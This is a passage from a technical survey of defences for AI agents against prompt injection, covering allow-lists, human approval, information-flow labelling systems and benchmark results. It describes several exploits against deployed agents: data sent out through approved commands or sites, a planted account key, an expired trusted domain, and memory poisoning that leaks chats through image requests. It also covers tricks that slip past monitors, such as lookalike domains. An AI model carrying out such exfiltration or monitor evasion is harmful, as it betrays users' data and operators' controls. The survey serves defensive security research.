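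The first is grounding, which means giving the policy's terms a definite meaning. A monitor can't enforce "Don't share sensitive data" until someone defines which data is sensitive. To check a payment against "Pay our usual supplier", it needs a record of who the supplier is and which account they use.

Checkability is the problem of comparing the wording of a request with the policy once the terms are fixed. Any automatic comparison will sometimes be wrong, but restricting how people phrase requests, or what policies can express, might make errors rare enough for the result to count as a guarantee. An extreme example would be a payment form with separate boxes for supplier, account and limit, but this would remove much of the convenience of an assistant.

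Synthesis is the problem of building the translator, which would need a known limit on how far its policies can depart from the user's words. The translator would also have to revise those policies as the task develops, without starting over.

Progent's solver can prove that one formal policy is no broader than another, but it cannot show that either policy matches what the user meant.

### What an allow-list really allows

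Even a policy that matches the user's wishes can fail when enforced. An operator may want to keep company secrets inside the company, but the monitor can check only a command's name or a web address, and an approved command or address may allow more than the operator realised.

Claude Code's list of harmless commands failed when an attacker used `ping` to send out secret keys. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a report by the researcher who found the flaw. In its vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

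A similar flaw appeared in 2026, this time involving an approved website, Hugging Face. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, an attacker could make Claude Code fetch files from the attacker's own pages on the site. Hugging Face counts downloads, so the attacker could read stolen data from which counters had gone up, even though no secret appeared in any request.

Anthropic describes another case in Cowork, which needs access to Anthropic's own servers to work, so they were on its list of allowed network destinations. An attacker planted a file containing instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. The proxy now also checks that each request carries the credential issued to that user's session. Anthropic concluded that allowing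 a site gives the agent access to every function the site offers.

An entry on a list of trusted sites can also become dangerous without anyone editing the list. In September 2025, the security firm Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. According to an article published by O'Reilly, the researchers paid about five dollars for a domain that was on Salesforce's list of trusted sites but whose registration had expired. They hid instructions in a form for sales enquiries, and the agent sent customer data to that domain.

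The article recommends checking the arguments of each action and gives a sample rule for approving invoices. The rule sets a limit of $50,000, requires a vendor from an approved register and refers anything above $10,000 to a person. But it doesn't check the account number. In attack B the vendor is genuine and only the account is false, so the invoice would pass the rule unless the payment system took the account from its own records.

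Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much such details matter. They ran 33 variants of attack against four monitors:

| Monitor | Variants it let through |
|---|---|
| Checks only which tool the agent calls | 27 |
| Also checks arguments, in a simple way | 18 |
| Checks arguments carefully | 6 |
| Allows only the specific actions the task needs, and tracks confidential data | 1 |

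Some variants beat the simple checks by adding a second recipient to an approved one, or by using a domain that resembles an approved domain. Such checks are easy to get wrong. For example, the sample rule in Conseca's paper looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept `bob@work.com.example.net`, which is on someone else's domain.

Aljumaily and colleagues then tested two small open models with fixed attacks. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, and the strictest monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. In their simulations, the attacks that got past this monitor put false content in permitted actions, such as an untrue report or a dangerous link in an email the agent was supposed to send.

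### Asking a person

When a policy does not determine whether an action is acceptable, the system can ask the user. Claude Code originally did this for most commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate does, because most of the requests behind that rate were probably harmless. In a study that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers did coding work with Claude, and one of the approval requests they saw showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue made human approval,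 already a poor check, even less reliable.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product, which now uses a model to approve most actions by default. But users' behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with the result. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and such a program can do almost anything.

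The model that checks actions in place of the user reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so web pages, files and the agent's own explanations can't influence it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It is less likely than a tired person to overlook a dangerous action, but it is a classifier and still makes mistakes. Anthropic advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

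An attacker can also get past a reviewer by making an agent ask repeatedly. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests, judging each independently, has an 88% chance of letting through at least one of 20. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without a monitor let a fully hijacked agent take severe actions in 92.6% of cases, even when the reviewer never tired. They suggest an approval budget for each task, after which the system refuses all further requests. With a budget of three, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests would have a 27% chance of letting at least one through.

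Approval works better when people get fewer requests and can judge what they are approving. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval.

It is worth asking the user to approve payments to unfamiliar accounts, because these payments are rare and the user can find out whether they are genuine. The approval screen also needs to show the supplier's old account number. Without it, the screen in attack B looks the same as the one for a genuine payment.

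## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Information flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and restricts where the labelled data may go. CaMeL does this with tags, which let a policy allow an account number from one source and block it from another.

Labels can also control how an agent uses information after gaining access to it. A sandbox controls only whether the agent can reach the information, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, give the example of opening a web address, which is usually harmless, but not if the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of approved sites has to allow both cases or block both.

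### Denning's lattice

The mathematics dates from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which assigns every piece of data in a computer to a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In a military system, confidential information may flow into a secret file, but not the other way round. Classes don't have to be ranked in a single order. A system with medical, financial and criminal records can have a class for each combination, and a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only where both are allowed.

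When a program combines data from classes A and B, the result belongs to a class written A ⊕ B, which must meet two conditions:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B. The result is at least as restricted as each input.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. The result is no more restricted than it needs to be.

Classes ordered in this way form a lattice. A program may store a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ in b only if the combined class of a₁, …, aₙ may flow into the class of b. A sequence of operations follows this rule if each operation does, so a monitor can check one operation at a time.

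Schneider showed that monitoring a single run cannot establish whether an email influenced a payment. Label-based systems instead enforce a stricter rule based on whether the email was among the inputs.

### Labelling the invoice

Labels for agents usually have two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. The rule for joining two labels, now usually written with ⊔ instead of ⊕, is

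(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is trusted only if i₁ and i₂ both are, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains the people who may read both inputs. In invoice attack B, where the supplier Acme's message contains a thief's account number, the labels work like this:

1. The user's request to pay the invoice has the label (trusted, everyone).
2. The message has the label (untrusted, {user, Acme}).
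3. The assistant uses both to find the account number, so the number's label is (trusted, everyone) ⊔ (untrusted, {user, Acme}) = (untrusted, {user, Acme}).
4. The policy for payments requires a trusted account number. Untrusted data may not flow there, so the monitor refuses the payment.

Like CaMeL's policy against using outside text in payments, this one blocks payment of legitimate invoices. The assistant can still pay if it takes Acme's account number from the company's own trusted records and the policy accepts an untrusted amount.

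The monitor can block attack A, the order to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, for two reasons. The assistant decided to forward the mail after reading untrusted text, and the stranger is not among the people allowed to read the mail.

### Flows through decisions

Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes with a value, from implicit flows, in which a value affects which statements the program runs. Suppose b starts at 1 and the program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. To prevent such leaks, a system must allow a branch only if data of the condition's security class may flow into everything the branch might change.

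Denning describes a theoretical machine, designed by Fenton, that does this by keeping a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the condition's label to that label and checks every assignment in the branch against the result. It restores the earlier label when the program leaves the branch.

### Why labels spread

Whatever a language model reads stays in the conversation and could affect anything it writes later, so the system can never safely restore an earlier label. To be cautious, it must assume that every output depends on every earlier input and give the output all of those inputs' labels. The conversation's label can therefore only become more restrictive, a problem known as label creep.

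Suppose the assistant reads a newsletter in the morning, and in the afternoon the user asks it to pay the rent. The newsletter has nothing to do with the rent, but reading it made the conversation untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment. The set of permitted readers can also shrink as the assistant reads more. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. After enough documents, the assistant may be unable to send anything to anyone but the user.

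### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that limits label creep by hiding data from the model until the model needs it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time:

1. **Label.** When a tool returns a result, FIDES labels each part of it, such as an email's sender, subject and body.
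2. **Hide.** If a part's label would make the conversation more restricted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. **Plan.** The model chooses the next tool call and can pass variables to it by name. It can ask a quarantined model a question about a variable, in which case the answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels. It can also open a variable and read the contents, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.
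4. **Check.** Before the call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with the tool's policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the arguments, are trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.
5. **Continue.** If the call passes, FIDES runs it and labels the result.

A policy can treat each argument differently. For a Slack message, it might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text, so the agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

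Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label creep explains why the ordinary agent completed far fewer banking and Slack tasks once the checks were on. FIDES recovered part of the loss, but completed only about half of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which the policy forbids. In the travel setting, most tools could run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text only made the agent's work harder. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from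 41% to 68%.

Without checks, fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data lets the agent get more done while they are on.

FIDES covers only explicit flows, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about secret data. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent used a tool that can read secrets.

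### Removing text that doesn't matter

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with label creep by estimating which parts of the conversation the next step depends on. One version makes this estimate with a second language model, and another uses a small neural network trained on measurements of how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input.

RTBAS joins the labels of the relevant parts, then removes everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one before the model chooses its next action. In the rent example, it would classify the newsletter as irrelevant and remove it, so the payment could go ahead. If the action still breaks the policy, RTBAS prompts the user to confirm it.

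The label stays correct even if the estimate is wrong. If RTBAS mistakenly treats an untrusted passage as irrelevant, the model doesn't see it and may fail at the task. If RTBAS treats too much as relevant, the user gets unnecessary questions. A fallible model is therefore much safer here than in a filter, where a mistake lets the attack through. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo that broke its policies, and that the agent completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack.

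### Endorsement and controlled release

Some tasks require moving data against the usual direction. Endorsement allows this for untrusted data, and declassification, or controlled release, allows it for confidential data by making it available to people who could not otherwise read it.

Costa and colleagues propose endorsing data according to how much information it can carry. If the quarantined model may only answer yes or no, an attacker can control at most one bit through the answer. A policy could accept such an answer to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" while rejecting free text from the same email. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

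The amount of information is an imperfect guide to the danger. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent one, and 27 yes-or-no answers together can specify any eight-digit account number. A better test is whether every possible answer would be acceptable. A choice among the company's existing suppliers comes closer to passing, because an attacker couldn't send the money to a new account, though they could still send it to the wrong supplier.

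Costa and colleagues describe a policy for controlled release, which lets the agent send confidential data to a new reader only if the decision to send it came from trusted inputs. The user can then share a private document on purpose, but a stranger's email can't make the agent share it.

The user can also endorse data directly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. The user has to approve all ten actions if the agent reads the email as untrusted text, but makes only one decision if they endorse the email first.

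That one decision is riskier than any of the ten, because it covers the whole email and the user makes it before seeing what the agent will do. A user who endorses an invoice without noticing an instruction in invisible text also endorses that instruction. Endorsing only the account number, after phoning the supplier, would be much safer. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for confidential data because whether to release it depends heavily on the situation. Instead, they have the user approve each call.

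### Planning for fewer approvals

Researchers often compare a protected agent that gets no help with an unprotected agent that may do anything. Kolluri and colleagues consider this unfair, since a real agent without such protection would ask for approval before each consequential action. They propose counting approvals as well as completed tasks:

*TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)*

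TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the actions it intends to take next. It can then look for a plan that breaks no policy, or choose between one endorsement and several approvals.

Prudentia, running o3-mini, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any user approval, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked about every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, against 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request.

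Flowsh applies labels to the command line, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the check. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so an untrusted download is still marked untrusted when the agent opens it a week later.

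In one example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published work. One of the papers it downloads contains an instruction to install a program that would send the design to an attacker. Flowsh lets the agent download and read the papers, and asks for approval only when the agent tries to install and run the program.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol against a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe:

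| Tasks | Measure | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and research work | Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office and research work | Tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |

Flowsh also took 17–34% longer. In the attack tests, the attacker chose everything the model wrote after the hostile text reached it. In 39 of 45 such runs, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack. People who approve requests out of habit should notice an attack more easily when harmless requests are rare, but these tests used a perfect approver and did not measure this.

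Labels can also show when a person should review a permitted action. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully hijacked agent behind their strictest monitor did something unauthorised in 23.1% of runs. Asking a person to review permitted actions once the agent had read untrusted text cut this to 8.7%, but added about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

### Who assigns the first label

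All these systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly when it first arrives. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults. Flowsh lets the operator choose the default, and its example configuration treats unlabelled files as untrusted and private.

The FIDES tests avoided much of the difficulty of choosing labels, because Costa and colleagues used the AgentDojo attacks to choose them, labelling a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. The absence of successful attacks is good evidence that the checks work once the labels are right, but little evidence that an operator could have chosen the right labels before seeing the attacks. Flowsh's tests treated package repositories as trusted, although outsiders can publish code on many of them.

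A label records where data came from, not whether it is true. If the operator labels Acme's messages as trusted and a thief breaks into Acme's email, the thief can send a false account number that carries a trusted label, and the payment goes through.

### Two rules that need no new software

A team can apply the same idea without tracking individual values, by treating the whole agent as a single container. Willison's "lethal trifecta", from a 2025 blog post, is a warning against combining three things in one agent:

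- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that an attacker could use to steal the data.

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Flowsh uses a more precise rule for network requests, blocking a request only if the agent has actually read both untrusted and confidential data and the destination is not allowed to receive that data.

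Flowsh's results give some idea of how much such a rule limits what an agent can do. With nobody available to approve requests, the agent completed every task whose inputs were all trusted or all public. It completed only 22.2% of the tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data. About half of the office and research tasks were of this mixed kind.

The trifecta is about stolen data, so it misses attack B, in which the thief takes money. An assistant that can read invoices and make payments, but has no private data to leak, would pass the test and still pay the thief.

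Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three, because it reads outsiders' messages, has access to the user's bank account and makes payments. Under Meta's rule, the payment in attack B would therefore need human approval or another reliable check.

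An agent that follows the rule and has only two of the properties can still cause harm. Suppose the company removes the payment tool, so that the assistant can only read the invoice and the company's files and display the payment details. It now has properties A and B but not C. The thief's account number still appears on the screen, and the user may type it into the bank's website. An agent with A and C but not B, such as one that answers public reviews, could post an attacker's false statements under the company's name.

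## Whether principle-based defences hold against new attacks

The filters and training methods that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly looked strong against fixed attacks. Most of the evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent also comes from fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these defences may be just as premature. There is some reason to expect them to do better, because an attacker can beat a filter with text that gets past it and persuades the agent, but beating a monitor also takes a harmful action that the policy allows, or a way to change the policy.

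### An attack on Progent's policy writer

In Progent, ordinary code checks the agent's tool calls, but a language model writes most of the policy and can revise it after reading what a tool returned. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues targeted this model. They injected an instruction to carry out a harmful action and described the action as a necessary step that was already authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

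The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. It paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal in the same setting, and the whole test was run three times. Utility in the table is the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, built-in attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent, built-in attack |
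|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and adapting the attack did not raise it. But the adaptive attack may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the action sound routine also made the order less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. In the banking setting, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the built-in one, but the difference was only about three successes versus one in 72 cases.

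The office setting did not test Progent's security, because the agent ignored every injection there even without a defence. In one case, the user asked how many appointments there were on a certain day. The agent read a calendar entry containing an order to forward a security code, but only listed the appointments. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks.

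The protection also reduced utility from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, had found almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o, so much of the drop is probably due to a weak policy writer.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach. They acknowledge that they tested one defence with one hand-written attack, and that they did not try an attack that uses only actions the policy already permits. Invoice attack B, the genuine-looking invoice with a thief's account number, is such an attack unless the policy checks the supplier list.

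### Stronger attackers

Ma and colleagues, whose program revises its attacks according to which ones succeed, provide better evidence for Progent. Of the ten defences they tested, five kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The program then found working attacks against four of those five, but not against Progent.

This attacker searched much harder than Narisetty and colleagues did, but it had no information about which defence it faced, so nothing directed it at the policy writer in particular. An automated search that starts from a full description of Progent would be a more demanding test than either of these tests.

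Researchers can also test a monitor without finding a clever injection, by assuming that the attacker already controls the model, as Aljumaily and colleagues did in some of their tests. This measures the monitor alone, whereas in an ordinary test a low attack success rate may be partly due to the model's own resistance.

The sharpest contrast between the two kinds of defence comes from a simpler problem, stopping a model from revealing secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that held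 used ordinary code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

This supports the general argument for putting the check outside the model. But searching a reply for a known secret is much easier for a program than working out whether an account number belongs to a supplier or a thief.

### Tasks that change along the way

A defence can also survive new attacks by preventing the agent from doing much. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what a tool returns. A defence can therefore hold the agent to its first plan with little effect on how many AgentDojo tasks it completes.

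AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 test cases that include an attack. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way, such as "log in first" on a checkout page. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent can choose from about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

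The table shows some of the results for two models. The DRIFT defence plans the tool calls in advance, like CaMeL, but has a second component that can approve departures from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
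| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 58.3% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 11.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, with these models or the two others in the comparison, so its score is no better than an agent with no tools would get. Progent can change its policy during a task, but with so many tools to choose from, its policy writer struggled to set the right permissions. The mistakes accumulated until, late in a task, Progent was blocking almost every tool the agent needed.

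The filter PIGuard failed for a related reason. It could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, so it blocked both. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, achieved the best compromise. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time.

These figures are a poor estimate of how much the defences would hinder agents in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require a change of plan. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one way for a restricted agent to get past an obstacle. The benchmark contains new tasks but uses AgentDojo's standard attack, so it does not test adaptive attacks. Li also led the work on DRIFT, which did better than the other structural defences. Still, CaMeL and Progent scored so low that these factors probably don't fully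 explain their results. An assistant that has to log in to a supplier's website before it can download an invoice would run into the same difficulty.

### An agent with only one tool

Progent and CaMeL both assume that an agent acts through separate tools with clear purposes, such as one for sending mail and another for making payments. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have only a command line. At each turn, the agent writes one command, which might read a file, edit the project, install software or contact a website.

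Neither defence can run on such an agent in its published form, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote simplified versions. Their version of Progent splits each command into its parts and checks them against a list of what the user's task needs. Their "CaMeL-style" defence derives a data-flow policy from the user's request and blocks commands that break it. Nothing the agent reads later can change the policy. The team tested each model on the same 200 combinations of task and attack, with and without each defence.

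| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL-style | Attack success, simplified Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Nine of the ten changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the tenth is an increase. The simplified Progent also cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 54% to 17%, and the share Gemini completed from 71.5% to 25.5%.

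The simplified version of CaMeL has no separate planner and no quarantined model, so the agent reads the attacker's text before deciding what to do next. CaMeL prevents this, so the result does not show that CaMeL itself fails. Nguyen and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to their own versions.

The result also depends on the choice of attacks. Data-flow rules are best at preventing data theft, but none of the 20 attacks in this test tries to steal data. Many damage the project the agent is working on. One makes the agent install an old version of a code library with a known flaw, and another adds a line that makes the project's automatic checks always pass. A programming agent needs permission to edit project files, and a rule that allows useful edits will also allow these attacks unless it takes account of what each edit does.

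The scoring may also understate the benefit. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if it had adopted the attacker's goal. The people who checked the model's verdicts were instructed to count even unsuccessful attempts. An attack may therefore count as a success even if a monitor blocks the harmful command.

INFUSE also has an automatic check for real damage, but the comparison of these two defences uses only the judge's scores. Across the whole benchmark, the judge flagged 3,367 runs in which the automatic check found no damage. When Nguyen and colleagues inspected a sample of disagreements, the most common reason was that the agent had begun to comply without producing the result the attacker wanted.

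The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the benchmark, a cost limit ended many of this model's runs early, which made it look safer than it was. If that also happened here, the starting figure of 6.5% is too low.

Changing the model's behaviour worked better in these tests. Meta SecAlign cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a large one. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, repeatedly telling agents to ignore instructions in files and command output cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. But these attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Meta SecAlign had done badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. INFUSE therefore gives little reason to prefer training over a well-placed monitor.

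A defence's rules may not protect a different kind of agent as well as they protected the original. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which have more structured tools, only 22% worked again. The software around a model can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds, even when nobody has added a defence to it.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

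If security principles are as stable as their supporters believe, a short list of them should account for attacks found in real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven such attacks using five principles. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, come from the 1975 list. Tamper resistance means an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. Secure information flow keeps sensitive data from reaching untrusted places. The fifth, "human weak link", requires designers to allow for people's mistakes.

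The attack on ChatGPT's memory involves several of these at once. It affected ChatGPT's app for Mac computers and worked like this:

1. The user has ChatGPT read a website or document that contains an injection.
2. The injection makes ChatGPT save the attacker's instruction in Memories, a feature that carries information about the user into later conversations.
3. In those conversations, the saved instruction makes ChatGPT display an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's text included in the image's address.
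4. The app requests the image, and the request delivers the text to the attacker.

The paper finds three broken principles. The first is tamper resistance, because outside text could change Memories, which is supposed to be a trusted record of the user's preferences. The second is least privilege, because the app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. The third is secure information flow, because private conversations reached an untrusted server.

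A rule based on any one of these could have stopped the theft, however the attacker worded the injection. The rules differ in what else they would have prevented. Blocking unknown servers, for example, would have kept the conversations private but left the attacker's instruction in the memory, where it could influence later answers.

The paper's summary table ticks only tamper resistance and secure information flow for this attack, leaving out least privilege. Two other attacks have similar discrepancies. The description of an attack on the code editor Cursor names four principles, but the table ticks two. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, the table ticks the human weak link, which the description does not mention. The totals therefore depend on which part of the paper one counts:

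| Principle | Attacks ticked in the summary table | Attacks according to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper, and most of them steal data. Unsurprisingly, a principle about where data may go fits them all. None of the eleven resembles attack B, in which the agent pays the wrong person without leaking any data.

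### The hindsight objection

A designer can explain almost any breach afterwards as a broken principle, but explanations that fit every breach cannot help to predict the next one. If data got out, the information flow was insecure. If the agent could do something harmful, it had too many privileges. If a person approved the action, people were the weak link.

Other researchers can also explain the same kinds of attack with a different list. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose four properties that a secure agent must have at every step:

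- An authorised source issued the command.
- The agent's overall task is authorised.
- Each action serves that task.
- Information stays within the boundaries set for it.

Siu and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection mainly as a failure of the first property, because a web page or email has no authority to give orders. The five-principle analysis treats the same kind of attack mainly as a failure of information flow. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a list's fit with past attacks is weak evidence for that particular list.

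Attack B is harder to place among the four properties. The invoice contains no command, and the user authorised the task. The payment serves that task if the task was to pay the invoice, but not if it was to pay the supplier. After the theft, everyone would say the task was to pay the supplier, but the assistant had to act beforehand, with only the invoice to go on.

A more serious weakness is that the eleven cases include only attacks. A principle that forbade agents to do anything would account for all eleven. To be useful, a principle also has to permit legitimate actions, and these can look identical to attacks. Siu and colleagues found a plausible legitimate reason for all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and in WASP, a benchmark for web agents. For example, a user might change the recipient of a regular payment because the landlord has a new account. The label checks in the FIDES tests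 had this problem, since many legitimate banking tasks broke the same rule as the attacks.

Supporters of principles can reply that nobody invented them to fit these attacks, since least privilege and complete mediation are decades older than AI agents. Reviewers can also use some principles to find a fault before anyone exploits it. One of the eleven attacks was on Amp, a programming agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without approval. An injection could therefore make the agent add malicious commands to the list. This design breaks Anderson's 1972 rule that a monitor must be tamperproof, and a reviewer could have noticed the problem without knowing any injection techniques. The remedy is to stop the agent from changing the file.

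In the attack on ChatGPT Operator, a malicious page led the agent to another website where the user was logged in, had it copy personal details, and then had it paste them into the attacker's page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this as insecure information flow, but describes building a mechanism to prevent it as an open problem. Browser agents also copy text between sites as part of their normal work, so blocking all such copying would block legitimate tasks too.

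The hindsight objection is therefore strongest against secure information flow, which fits all eleven attacks but often leaves the designer to work out most of the defence. It is weaker against tamper resistance, which fits only two or three of the attacks but leads directly to a definite rule.

### A fairer test

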